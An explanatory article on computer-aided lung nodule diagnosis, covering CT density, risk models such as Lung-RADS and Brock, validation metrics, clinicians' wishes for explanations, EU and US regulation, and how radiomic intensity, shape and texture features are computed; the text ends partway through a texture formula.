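# Making radiomic features interpretable for clinicians in computer-aided lung nodule diagnosis

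## Lung nodules, CT scans and computer-aided diagnosis

A lung nodule is a small, roughly rounded spot in the lung, up to 30 mm across, visible on a computed tomography (CT) scan. Most nodules are harmless scars from old infections, small lymph nodes or benign growths. A few are early lung cancers, which can look much like harmless nodules on the scan. Computer-aided diagnosis uses software to estimate from the scan how likely a nodule is to be cancer. Many of these programs give a score without reasons, so researchers have looked for ways to tie the score to features doctors already look at, such as the nodule's size, density and edge shape.

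About a quarter of chest CT scans show a nodule, according to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a clinical review in the Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, and about 5% of nodules are malignant. Doctors find some nodules on scans for other complaints and others through screening programs, which offer low-dose CT to people whose age and smoking history put them at high risk. Finding the cancers early matters because five-year survival is about 65% for early-stage lung cancer and 10% for late-stage disease.

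### Density and the types of nodule

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the chest from many angles, and a computer works back from them to a three-dimensional grid of small boxes, or voxels. Each voxel holds one number, which records how strongly the tissue at that point weakens the X-rays. The unit is the Hounsfield unit (HU). If μ stands for the weakening per centimeter of tissue, then

HU = 1000 × (μ of the tissue − μ of water) / μ of water

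Water therefore has a value of 0 and air about −1000. Healthy lung, which is mostly air, is around −800, soft tissue is a little above 0, and calcium is in the hundreds. No screen can show that whole range with useful contrast, so radiologists view one part of it at a time, called a window. The lung window brings out faint differences in airy tissue. The mediastinal window, named after the space between the lungs, shows only denser material.

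Radiologists sort nodules by density. A solid nodule is dense enough to hide the blood vessels and airways running through it. A ground-glass nodule is a haze through which they remain visible, and it appears on the lung window but not on the mediastinal window. A part-solid nodule is a haze with a solid portion inside, and it carries the highest risk of cancer of the three types. Ground-glass nodules often come from inflammation and can disappear within three months, but those that persist may belong to a slow-growing family of adenocarcinomas, cancers of gland-forming cells. In both ground-glass and part-solid nodules, radiologists closely watch any solid portion, because its presence, size and growth suggest invasive potential (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Pulmonary nodules*).

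### The signs radiologists use

The risk that a nodule is malignant rises with its size, though not linearly. Solid nodules under 8 mm have a less than 2% chance of being malignant, and doctors generally consider doing more than monitoring once a nodule reaches 8 mm.

Growth is a stronger warning sign. In *What Is the Magnitude of the Risk of Malignancy*, Long and colleagues (2026) reviewed the follow-up scans of 24,604 participants in the National Lung Screening Trial, the large American trial of CT screening. Growth in an existing nodule was associated with about 20 times the odds of a lung cancer diagnosis, and a new nodule with about four times the odds. Growth is hard to measure because a nodule that doubles in volume gains only about 26% in diameter, so an 8 mm nodule becomes a 10 mm one. Radiologists usually require a change of about 1.5 mm before they call it growth, since hand measurements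 vary by nearly that much. A 5 mm nodule can therefore double in volume without reaching that threshold. Malignant solid nodules typically double in volume within 400 days, while malignant ground-glass nodules take 669 days on average.

The edge of the nodule also helps indicate the risk of cancer. Some nodules are spiculated, with fine needle-like lines radiating from the border, often a sign of cancer spreading along vessels. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* gives a relative risk of more than five for spiculation. A smooth margin lowers the risk to about a fifth, while lobulation, a border with rounded bulges, raises the risk by only about 10%.

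Calcification that fills the nodule, sits at its center, forms layers or looks like popcorn suggests a benign cause. Off-center, speckled or shapeless deposits raise concern about cancer. Visible fat suggests a hamartoma, a benign growth. Nodules in the upper lobes are about twice as likely to be malignant as those elsewhere in the lungs.

### What happens after a finding

A doctor can leave the nodule alone, repeat the scan, order a PET-CT, take a biopsy or refer the patient for surgery. A solid nodule under 6 mm in a low-risk patient needs no follow-up. If it is 6 to 8 mm, the patient has another CT in 6 to 12 months. PET-CT adds a radioactive sugar that active tissue takes up, but it can miss subsolid cancers and those under 8 mm, and infections can take up the sugar as tumors do. Doctors take a biopsy by passing a needle through the chest wall or an instrument down the airways. When cancer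 is nearly certain, a surgeon may remove the nodule without a biopsy first.

Treating a benign nodule as suspicious exposes a healthy person to procedures that can collapse a lung and, rarely, kill. Up to 45% of people who have a nodule biopsied turn out to have a benign one, according to the review *Radiomics and artificial intelligence for risk stratification of pulmonary nodules*. Dismissing a malignant nodule, however, gives the cancer time to spread. The usual compromise is a repeat scan, but this can be falsely reassuring if done too soon. McCusker, Ellis and colleagues (2026) report in *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* that only 7% of 76 cancers found by screening had grown measurably at three months.

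Doctors also weigh the two errors differently. One may advise a biopsy once the estimated risk passes 10%, another only above 20% or 30%. If a patient's estimated risk is 15%, the first doctor would advise a biopsy and the second would schedule a follow-up scan.

### Two sets of readable rules

Doctors had ways to turn these signs into decisions well before deep learning. The American College of Radiology (ACR) created Lung-RADS in 2014 for reporting screening scans. It is a lookup table in which the radiologist uses the nodule's type, size and behavior to find a category and a recommended next step. The version below comes from ACR's *Lung RADS 2022* (2022), with the cancer risks from *Navigating pulmonary nodules*. The sizes are for solid nodules on a first scan.

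| Category | Solid nodule at first scan | Estimated cancer risk | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, or clearly benign features | Under 1% | Scan in 12 months |
| 2 | Under 6 mm | Under 1% | Scan in 12 months |
| 3 | 6 to under 8 mm | 1–2% | Scan in 6 months |
| 4A | 8 to under 15 mm | 5–15% | Scan in 3 months, possibly PET-CT |
| 4B | 15 mm or more | Over 15% | Further imaging, biopsy or referral |
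| 4X | Category 3 or 4 with another suspicious sign, such as spiculation | Over 15% | As for 4B |

Category 0 is for incomplete scans and probable infections. The cut-offs differ widely between types of nodule. On a first scan, a 17 mm solid nodule falls in category 4B, a 17 mm part-solid nodule with a 5 mm solid portion in category 3, and a 17 mm pure ground-glass nodule in category 2.

The Brock model, also known as PanCan after the Pan-Canadian screening study behind it, gives a probability instead of a category. It has nine inputs:

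- the patient's age, sex, family history of lung cancer and emphysema (lung damage, usually from smoking);
- the nodule's size, type, spiculation and location in an upper lobe;
- the number of nodules in the scan.

The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Anyone with the weights can redo the calculation and see how much an input such as spiculation contributed. The inputs still require judgment. In *Malignancy risk estimation of pulmonary nodules in screening CTs*, which compared the model with human readers, an experienced radiologist had to score nodule type, emphysema and spiculation by eye.

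Researchers built the model on 12,029 nodules from screening, of which 144 were malignant, so it fits first screening scans best. It also does not account for growth. Australia's national screening program, which McCusker and colleagues describe, therefore uses it only for a person's first scan and an adapted Lung-RADS afterward. People with a risk below 1.5% have another scan in 24 months, those in the bands between 1.5% and 30% have one in 12, 6 or 3 months, and those at 30% or more are referred to a specialist. Only 18% of thoracic surgeons and 31% of lung physicians regularly use any such model.

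### Detection and diagnosis by computer

Software for lung nodules does two jobs. Computer-aided detection (CADe) searches the scan and marks possible nodules. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) estimates whether a nodule that has already been found is malignant. Some systems do both, including the one in *Computer-aided detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) system for lung cancer*. The two can fail separately, since a detector may find every nodule without distinguishing the dangerous ones, and even an excellent diagnostic model cannot assess a nodule that nobody has marked.

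Early CADx programs used features that their designers chose. Software or a radiologist outlined the nodule, fixed formulas converted the voxels inside into numbers for shape, intensity and texture (radiomic features), and a statistical model combined these numbers into a score. Newer programs mostly use deep neural networks, which learn from the voxels which patterns to use. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared one of these, Optellum's Lung Cancer Prediction network, which rates a nodule's risk on a ten-step scale. Such a network is a black box, meaning that users cannot trace how the network gets from the image to the score.

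### The LIDC-IDRI dataset

Much of the research on explaining such scores uses one public collection of CT scans, LIDC-IDRI. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes how seven academic centers and eight imaging companies assembled the collection's 1,018 scans from 1,010 patients.

Four radiologists, from a pool of twelve, read each scan in two rounds. They worked alone in the first round, then saw each other's anonymous marks in the second and could revise their own, but they did not have to agree. Every radiologist who judged a lesion to be a nodule of at least 3 mm outlined it and rated its attributes, so each nodule has between one and four sets of ratings. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked this way, all four marked only 928. The organizers deliberately left the word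 "nodule" undefined, and the collection includes the radiologists' disagreements.

Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, give short meanings for the eight rated attributes:

- subtlety: how clearly the nodule stands out from the lung around it;
- internal structure: soft tissue, fluid, fat or air;
- calcification: its pattern, or its absence;
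- sphericity: how round the nodule is in three dimensions;
- margin: how sharp the border is;
- lobulation and spiculation: how far the border shows each of these signs;
- texture: solid, part-solid or ground-glass.

The radiologists also rated the likelihood of malignancy from 1 ("highly unlikely") through 3 ("indeterminate") to 5 ("highly suspicious"). These ratings are opinions based on the image. Only 268 of the scans come with any information on the patient's diagnosis, which is a problem when researchers treat the ratings as diagnoses.

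### Measuring how well a model works

A model's score becomes a yes-or-no prediction of malignancy once someone picks a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of malignant nodules that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of benign nodules that score below it. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms.

Take 1,000 nodules of which 100 are malignant. That 10% is close to the rate in two screening collections that Tushar and colleagues used, 9.0% and 10.6%. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%:

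| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the nodule | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Model clears the nodule | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only a third of the flagged nodules are cancers, and 10 cancers are among the 730 nodules that the model clears. If half of the 1,000 nodules were malignant, the same model would flag 450 cancers and 100 benign nodules, so 82% of the flagged nodules would be cancers. Experiments often use a similarly high share of malignant nodules. In 2022, Kim and colleagues tested the Optellum software by showing twelve clinicians 300 nodules, half of which were malignant.

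The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a model's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random malignant nodule above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example there are 90,000 pairs of one malignant and one benign nodule, and an AUC of 0.86 would mean that the model ranks 77,400 of them correctly. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, doubling every risk estimate would leave it unchanged but send far more people to biopsy. Calibration therefore has to be checked separately, for example by testing whether about 10% of nodules with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to be malignant.

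A model's results also depend on which patients' scans are used to test it. An external test uses patients from institutions or studies that supplied no training data. Tushar and colleagues trained their models on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, then tested them on held-out nodules from that trial and on nodules from Duke University. Their simplest comparison, nodule size alone, had an AUC of 0.86 on the trial nodules and 0.73 on the Duke nodules. A rule with a single input can overfit very little, so the drop probably came mostly from differences between the two groups of patients and nodules. These differences also affect more complex models, which may perform worse still because of any quirks they learned from their training scans.

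### Readable models and added explanations

There are two main ways to give a doctor reasons along with a score. An inherently interpretable model uses a calculation that people can read, such as the Brock model with its nine weighted inputs. A concept bottleneck model applies this idea to images by first estimating attributes such as spiculation and margin from the scan, then computing the diagnosis from those estimates. A post hoc explanation instead applies a second method to the output of an unchanged black-box model. SHAP, a widely used example, divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the input features. The doctor then relies on two calculations, and the second may misrepresent the first. A bottleneck model avoids that risk because it computes the diagnosis from the named attributes, but its "spiculation" is still an estimate. As Tushar and colleagues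 point out, its clinical value depends on whether that estimate matches what a radiologist means by the word.

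## Why clinicians ask for explanations

Doctors ask for explanations of a software score for several reasons, and an explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another. A radiologist looking at a suspicious scan wants to know whether to believe that particular score, while hospital staff choosing software want to know whether its scores are reliable in general.

### Purposes of an explanation

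The most immediate purpose of an explanation is to catch an error in the case at hand. Suppose a model doubles the odds of cancer when it detects spiculation, and it gives a nodule a risk of 12%. The radiologist sees that the supposed spicules are a blood vessel running into the nodule. Removing spiculation halves the odds and lowers the risk to about 6%, below the 10% at which some doctors would advise a biopsy. The radiologist can make this correction only if the software shows what it measured, such as the nodule's outline, diameter and attributes. A heat map, which colors the parts of a scan that most influenced a network, is less helpful here. It can suggest an error if it highlights a rib, but if it highlights the nodule, the radiologist still has to guess which of the nodule's features influenced the network.

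Explanations can also help when the reader and the software disagree. A radiologist who thinks a nodule is harmless may see a malignancy score of 80%. A counterfactual explanation describes how the image would have to differ for the score to change. If the score would drop to 20% with a smooth border, and the radiologist thinks the border is already smooth, they can re-examine the border. The software's past accuracy on similar nodules then helps them judge how much weight to give the score. Not every reader will reconsider. In Santos, Santos and colleagues' *Evaluation of the influence of human factors towards a new AI-CADe/x system*, twelve radiologists read 240 cases with and without software. The five who considered its suggestions even when these challenged their first assessment gained about twice as much from the software as the other seven, although the groups are too small to prove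 much.

A doctor who recommends a biopsy has to justify it to the patient, and often to a tumor board, the meeting where specialists agree on a patient's care. The board has more to discuss if it hears that a solid 14 mm nodule has a spiculated edge and has grown since the last scan than if it sees only a score of 8 out of 10. The explanation has to use radiologists' terms, and it needs fidelity, meaning that it reflects what the network responded to. If a post hoc explanation cites spiculation when the network responded to something else, the doctor will give the patient a reason that played no part in the score. Patients may also need other information, such as their risk in plain numbers and what a biopsy or a wait would involve. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

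Developers and auditors use explanations to check whether a model relies on an artifact, something that accompanies cancer in the training scans without being a sign of it. For example, if most of the cancers came from one hospital, a network could learn to recognize the image noise of that hospital's scanner. A doctor with a single patient would probably not notice, because the evidence is a pattern over hundreds of cases in which a feature or region keeps affecting the score when it should not. Testing the model at other hospitals can expose the same fault as a drop in accuracy, but it does not identify the cause.

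Finally, manufacturers and hospitals have legal duties, which mostly require a description of the software as a whole, including its intended use, accuracy and known limits. Someone can write this description once and keep it up to date.

### What clinicians say they want

*A 'Grounded Theory' exploration of stakeholders' opinions of Radiology AI* (Rainey, Gill and McFadden, 2026) reports interviews from the RAPID-LC study with patients and six clinicians who work with lung cancer in Northern Ireland. The clinicians wanted robust, transparent validation that continues after the software is in use, and education in using it. The patients were happy to leave the scrutiny to clinicians. Both groups welcomed AI as a way to shorten waiting times, but neither accepted AI that acts on its own.

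The six clinicians were two nurses, an oncologist, a medical physicist, a radiographer and an anesthetist. None was a radiologist or a lung physician, the people most likely to see a nodule score. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what hospital staff want before AI is introduced than of what someone reading a scan wants shown with it.

The twelve radiologists in the study by Santos and colleagues had used such software. On a five-point scale, their median trust was 4 for its detection of nodules and 3 for its diagnosis. One likely reason for the difference is that a radiologist can check a detection by looking at the marked spot, whereas nothing on the scan confirms that the risk of malignancy is 35%.

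*Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports a survey that addressed explanations more directly. In late 2021, 47 of Sweden's roughly 105 breast radiologists rated how much different kinds of information would help them judge whether to trust an AI assessment.

| Information about the system | Would help to a high or somewhat high degree |
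|---|---|
| How it continues to learn once in use | 83.0% |
| Which data trained it | 76.6% |
| How people labeled the training data | 74.5% |
| What in the image caused the score | 74.5% |
| Which kinds of expert helped develop it | 68.1% |
| What would have to differ in the image to change the score | 59.6% |
| Its code or algorithms | 36.2% |

Clinicians therefore rank the reasons for an individual score as highly as facts about how the developers built the system. The low figure for code suggests that publishing a model's source code would do little to help the doctors who use it.

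The list did not include proven accuracy, so the percentages cannot show whether these radiologists would rank validation above explanation. Their written comments give some indication. Several called proven validity a condition for trusting a system, and wanted documents showing that it performs at least as well as a radiologist and works with the equipment at their own site. One wrote, "you need to test the system on your own material first." Others thought radiologists should not have to weigh such information once a device is certified. One of them pointed out that few radiologists understand the physics and algorithms behind an MRI image.

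Two-thirds of the respondents believed they could judge whether an AI assessment was correct, although only a quarter rated their knowledge of AI as high or somewhat high. These answers are compatible if the respondents meant that they would judge the assessment by looking at the mammogram themselves. A doctor who works that way needs an explanation that refers to something visible in the image.

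The interviews and comments suggest that clinicians require validation before they use a tool and see explanations of individual results as a welcome addition. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few dozen people, most of whom read mammograms. What people say they want also may not improve their decisions.

### What products show now

In Europe, a medical product needs a CE mark, which indicates that it meets EU requirements. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 CE-marked AI products for lung nodules on the market at the start of 2025. Fourteen detect and measure nodules, and twelve assess growth. Only nine estimate the risk of malignancy, five with the PanCan (Brock) model and four with a proprietary AI score.

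A doctor can follow the PanCan calculation if the product displays the inputs, and can look up what to do with the result because the British and European recommendations on nodules both include the model in their pathways. No recommendation covers what to do at a given AI score, so a doctor whose software reports a proprietary score of 20% has to decide alone how much weight to give it. However, an AI score may be better at distinguishing malignant nodules from benign ones. The RSNA, the North American radiology society, reports a test on benign and malignant nodules of matching size in which a deep learning model had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.60 for PanCan.

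Antonissen and colleagues also looked for the validation that clinicians ask for. They found 60 peer-reviewed studies of the 16 products, and none at all for six of the products. Of the 60 studies:

- 42 measured the software's diagnostic accuracy;
- 15 examined whether it changed radiologists' diagnoses;
- 1 examined its effect on treatment or follow-up;
- none measured patients' outcomes.

Only four studies tested the software prospectively, on patients as they came in, and fewer than half were independent of the vendor. Outsiders cannot easily fill the gaps in this evidence, because the detailed documentation supporting a CE mark is not public. The researchers had to rely on public material and vendors' answers, and six vendors did not answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, publishes a database of the devices it authorizes.

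Health services have nevertheless started to use these products. Germany's 2024 screening regulation requires computer-assisted detection and volume measurement on every screening scan. Britain has been more selective. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and devices, limited nodule software to research for people whose chest CT was done for reasons other than suspected lung cancer. It did so because there was too little evidence to recommend the software for that group, not because the software lacked explanations.

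Two recent FDA clearances show that vendors present their software differently. *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software* (Hall, 2026) describes qCT Lung, which reports a nodule's texture, calcification, spiculation, volume and diameter. In February, *FDA Issues 510(k) Clearance for AI-Powered Lung Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) focused on the accuracy of eyonis LCS, whose sensitivity and specificity are both above 90%. A radiologist can check a list of attributes against the scan. But the attributes may not explain a risk score shown beside them, because software can measure spiculation but compute the risk without it.

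### What the law requires

US rules emphasize testing. The FDA's regulation for software that helps diagnose suspicious lesions requires the manufacturer to describe the algorithm, show that the software improves readers' performance and state its limitations on the label. It leaves decisions about diagnosis and care to the clinician, and it does not require the software to give a reason for each score. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) noted that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved were black boxes. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis of its advice, but not software that analyzes medical images.

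The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies in addition to the EU's rules for medical devices. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment before sale. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), this requirement covers device classes IIa, IIb and III. At least ten of the 16 products in the European survey are certified in class IIa or IIb under the current device regulation.

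Two articles of the Act concern explanations. Article 13, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable," any capability to provide information that helps explain the output. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance and override the system. Neither article prescribes SHAP values or heat maps, and a manufacturer could probably satisfy both with a well-calibrated score, clear instructions and an honest account of where the software fails.

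None of this binds makers of medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties for such products by a year, to August 2, 2028. Software already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), explains that if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this deadline could apply to systems for many public hospitals.

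The duties may still shrink. Device makers lobbied to be subject only to the medical device rules, and the law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the Omnibus negotiators refused. But according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements because other product law already protects people equally well. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would revise the device rules and change the list that brings devices under the Act. Taylor Wessing expects the Act to apply to medical devices only to a limited extent if that proposal passes.

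The Act's right to an explanation does not cover patients assessed with nodule software. Article 86 lets people ask for the main elements of a decision that seriously affects them, but only when the system is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Nodule software is instead classed as high-risk through Annex I, the list of product laws. In a commentary on Article 86, AlgoSoc points out that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also offers a right to an explanation. That right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would not normally apply when a doctor considers the score and makes the decision.

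### Explanation or validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a strong case against asking for explanations. They argue that current methods cannot assure a doctor that an individual decision is right. A post hoc explanation only approximates the model, so it can be wrong when the model is right, or look sensible when the model is wrong. The doctor also has to interpret the explanation. When a heat map highlights a nodule, the network may have responded to the border, the density or an adjacent vessel, but people tend to assume that it used the feature they would have used, so a plausible heat map can raise their confidence in a wrong score.

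Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, both on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere. Doctors already prescribe some drugs, such as acetaminophen, on evidence that they work, although nobody fully understands how. Ghassemi's group would keep explanation methods for developers and auditors, who can use them to study a model's behavior over many cases.

Babic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, they call what a doctor gains from post hoc explanations "ersatz understanding," because the explanations leave the black box as opaque as before. Their warning does not extend to inherently interpretable models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued most forcefully for using such models from the start, so that no post hoc explanation is needed.

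Another reply is that validation measures a model's performance across a group of patients, which doesn't help a doctor decide whether the model is right about one of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 nodules, a doctor may know from validation that two-thirds of the model's alarms are false, but not whether a particular alarm is. Seeing a plainly wrong diameter in the explanation would help. Ghassemi and colleagues could answer that few errors are so visible, and that a doctor who finds nothing wrong with the explanation may trust the score more than it deserves.

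A further objection is that an accurate model does patients no good if doctors ignore it, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could save more lives. *Benchmarking of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists* (Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the LUNA25 challenge, a public competition to estimate the risk that nodules measuring 5 to 15 mm are cancerous. The best AI system had an AUC of 0.78 on 300 nodules, against an average of 0.69 for 75 radiologists. But the challenge tested the software alone, and its organizers say that it does not address how radiologists and AI interact. Some or all of the AI's advantage could disappear if radiologists overrule scores they find puzzling. Possible remedies include explanations and training, which the clinicians in the RAPID-LC interviews asked for.

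Validation should come before explanation, since explaining an unreliable score is of little use. At present, many nodule products lack the validation that Ghassemi and colleagues want to rely on, and explanations cannot make up for that. Whether explanations add anything once a model has been validated is still disputed. They do if they lead doctors to reject more wrong scores than right ones. Testing this requires experiments in which radiologists read the same nodules with and without explanations, including nodules that the software gets wrong.

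## How intensity, shape and texture are turned into numbers

To explain that a nodule scored high because its border is irregular, software needs a number for the irregularity. Radiomics is the computation of many such numbers from an image, mostly with short formulas. The results also depend on choices that researchers make before applying the formulas.

### Origins and standards

Early computer-aided diagnosis programs typically used 8 to 20 features. Around 2010 researchers began to extract hundreds or thousands, and the field took the name radiomics, according to *From Hand-Crafted to Deep Learning-based Cancer Radiomics* (Afshar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018). Researchers also wanted to predict survival and response to treatment, as well as diagnose disease. In the first large clinical study, Hugo Aerts and colleagues computed more than 400 features from the CT scans of 1,019 patients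 with lung or head-and-neck cancer. Another group later found that these features depended noticeably on tumor volume, so a feature labeled texture may partly measure size.

Many groups wrote their own software, and two programs could give different values for the same feature of the same image. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI), an international collaboration, was a response to this problem. Its reference manual, *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues, 2016), defines each feature and lists the value that correct software should obtain on two test images. The images are an artificial block of 5 × 4 × 4 voxels and a chest CT of a patient with lung cancer. *The ImSURE phantoms* reports that 25 research groups agreed on how to calculate 169 features. The manual gives no reference value for a few others, such as those that compare a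 tumor with the smallest ellipsoid enclosing it, because too few teams obtained the same number.

Many researchers now use PyRadiomics, a free Python package. Its documentation, *Radiomic Features*, notes where its formulas differ from IBSI's. For example, its kurtosis, a measure of how many voxels have extreme values, is always 3 higher than IBSI's. This does not matter within one study, but a kurtosis threshold published with one program would be wrong in another. Programs also differ in how they name features. *Benchmarking features from different radiomics toolkits / toolboxes using Image Biomarkers Standardization Initiative* (2020) notes that some use "maximum probability" for the feature that IBSI calls "joint maximum."

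### From the scan to gray levels

The hospital chooses the X-ray dose, slice thickness and image reconstruction method for each scan, all of which can affect the features. Researchers then choose which scans to use. In *Lung nodule classification using radiomics model trained on degraded SDCT images*, Liu, Corti and colleagues (2024) wanted to build a model for low-dose screening, but only 315 of their 1,010 LIDC-IDRI scans were low-dose. They added simulated noise to the other 695 and trained the model on those, keeping the real low-dose scans for validation and testing.

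A radiologist or a program outlines the nodule by marking which voxels belong to it. The result is a mask, a grid with 1 for each voxel inside the nodule and 0 for each voxel outside. Almost all later calculations use only the voxels inside, so an outline that includes a strip of healthy lung lowers the nodule's measured average density. Where several radiologists had outlined a nodule, Liu and colleagues merged the outlines into a consensus mask.

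CT voxels are often longer between slices than within them, for example 1 × 1 × 3 mm. A texture formula would then treat a neighbor 3 mm away like one 1 mm away, so software usually resamples the scan to cubic voxels. Resampling to 1 mm cubes requires estimating values that the scanner never measured, while resampling to 3 mm cubes discards detail. Zwanenburg and colleagues find no clear reason to prefer either. Brocki and Chung (2023) used 1 mm cubes in *Integration of Radiomics and Tumor Biomarkers in Interpretable Machine Learning Models*.

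The software also needs a rule for assigning values to the new voxels. Copying the nearest old voxel makes the image blocky. Fitting a smooth curve through many neighbors can produce densities outside the original range at sharp edges. A weighted average of the eight nearest voxels, the usual cautious choice, avoids both problems but blurs fine detail.

Researchers may limit the intensity range by excluding voxels inside the outline whose density suggests air or bone. IBSI's scheme therefore keeps two masks, with the full outline used for most shape features and the reduced one for intensity and texture.

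**Bins.** Texture formulas count how often certain gray levels occur together. With hundreds of possible Hounsfield values, most combinations would occur once or never, so software first groups the values into bins. It can give every bin the same fixed width:

bin = (HU − minimum) / width, rounded down, + 1

If the bins start at −1000 HU and are each 25 HU wide, a ground-glass voxel at −600 HU falls in bin 17 and a soft-tissue voxel at 40 HU falls in bin 42. Each bin number corresponds to the same HU range in every patient.

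The alternative is to divide the range between each nodule's lowest and highest values into a fixed number of bins, say 32. The bins are then 6.25 HU wide in a nodule whose densities span 200 HU and 25 HU wide in one that spans 800 HU. A difference of 10 HU between neighboring voxels, which may be only noise, always changes the bin in the more uniform nodule but usually not in the more varied one. The same bin number also represents different densities in different nodules. Zwanenburg and colleagues consider neither method better in general. However, a fixed bin width with the same minimum for every nodule preserves the link to Hounsfield units, which makes the results easier to relate to what a radiologist sees.

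### Intensity and shape

First-order features describe which densities occur in the nodule, regardless of where they occur. The simplest is the mean:

mean intensity = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Here x₁ to x_N are the densities of the N voxels in the nodule. A radiologist can read the mean as average density, but it doesn't show how density varies within the nodule. If half of a part-solid nodule is at −600 HU and half at 40 HU, its mean is −280 HU, the same as for a nodule that is −280 HU throughout.

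First-order entropy measures how evenly the voxels are spread over the bins:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of voxels in bin i, and Σ is the sum over all bins that contain voxels. The entropy is 0 if all voxels are in one bin, 1 bit if they are split equally between two bins, and 5 bits if they are split equally among 32. The distance between the bins has no effect. The part-solid nodule above has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a nodule whose voxels are split evenly between two adjacent bins, although the second nodule would look uniform on the screen.

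For shape, software covers the outlined region with a mesh of small triangles. Each triangle and a fixed point, the origin, together form a thin pyramid, and the volumes of these pyramids add up to the volume of the nodule:

V = |Σ a · (b × c) / 6|

Here a, b and c are the positions of a triangle's corners relative to the origin. Pyramids outside the nodule count as negative, so they cancel out. The surface area, A, is the sum of the triangles' areas. Software can also count voxels and multiply by the volume of one voxel, but this overestimates the volume of small objects. On IBSI's artificial block, counting gives 592 mm³ and the mesh gives 556 mm³. The difference matters for small nodules, since a 5 mm sphere contains only about 65 voxels of 1 mm.

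Two common shape features combine volume and surface:

surface-to-volume ratio = A / V

sphericity = (36πV²)^(1/3) / A

Sphericity is the surface area of a sphere with the nodule's volume, divided by the nodule's actual surface area. It is 1 for a sphere and lower for every other shape. The table compares the two features.

| Shape | Volume (mm³) | Surface (mm²) | Surface-to-volume ratio (per mm) | Sphericity |
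|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth sphere, 10 mm across | 524 | 314 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Smooth sphere, 20 mm across | 4,189 | 1,257 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Irregular shape with the volume of the 20 mm sphere but twice its surface | 4,189 | 2,513 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Cube with 10 mm sides | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Smooth ellipsoid, 30 × 10 × 10 mm | 1,571 | 772 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

The small smooth sphere, the large irregular shape and the cube all have a surface-to-volume ratio of 0.60, because the ratio depends on size as well as shape. Sphericity does not depend on size, but a low value can come from a rough surface or from a smooth, elongated shape. Elongation, the length of the second-longest axis divided by that of the longest, helps distinguish these cases. It is 1 for a sphere and 0.33 for the ellipsoid in the table.

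### Texture and the co-occurrence matrix

Texture features describe how gray levels are arranged. The best-known family comes from the gray-level co-occurrence matrix (GLCM), a table of how often each pair of gray levels occurs in neighboring voxels. Two small patches with only two gray levels show how it works.

| Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|
| 1 1 2 2 | 1 2 1 2 |
| 1 1 2 2 | 2 1 2 1 |
| 1 1 2 2 | 1 2 1 2 |
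| 1 1 2 2 | 2 1 2 1 |

Both patches contain eight 1s and eight 2s, so they have the same histogram, mean (1.5) and first-order entropy (1 bit).

To build the matrix for horizontal neighbors, the software records every adjacent pair in each row. A row of four has three pairs, so each patch has 12. It counts each pair in both directions, left to right and right to left, which makes 24.

| Pair of gray levels | Count in A | Share in A | Count in B | Share in B |
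|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 next to 1 | 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 next to 2 | 4 | 1/6 | 12 | 1/2 |
| 2 next to 1 | 4 | 1/6 | 12 | 1/2 |
| 2 next to 2 | 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Formulas then reduce the matrix to single numbers. With p(i, j) as the share of pairs with gray levels i and j, two of them are:

contrast = Σ (i − j)² p(i, j)

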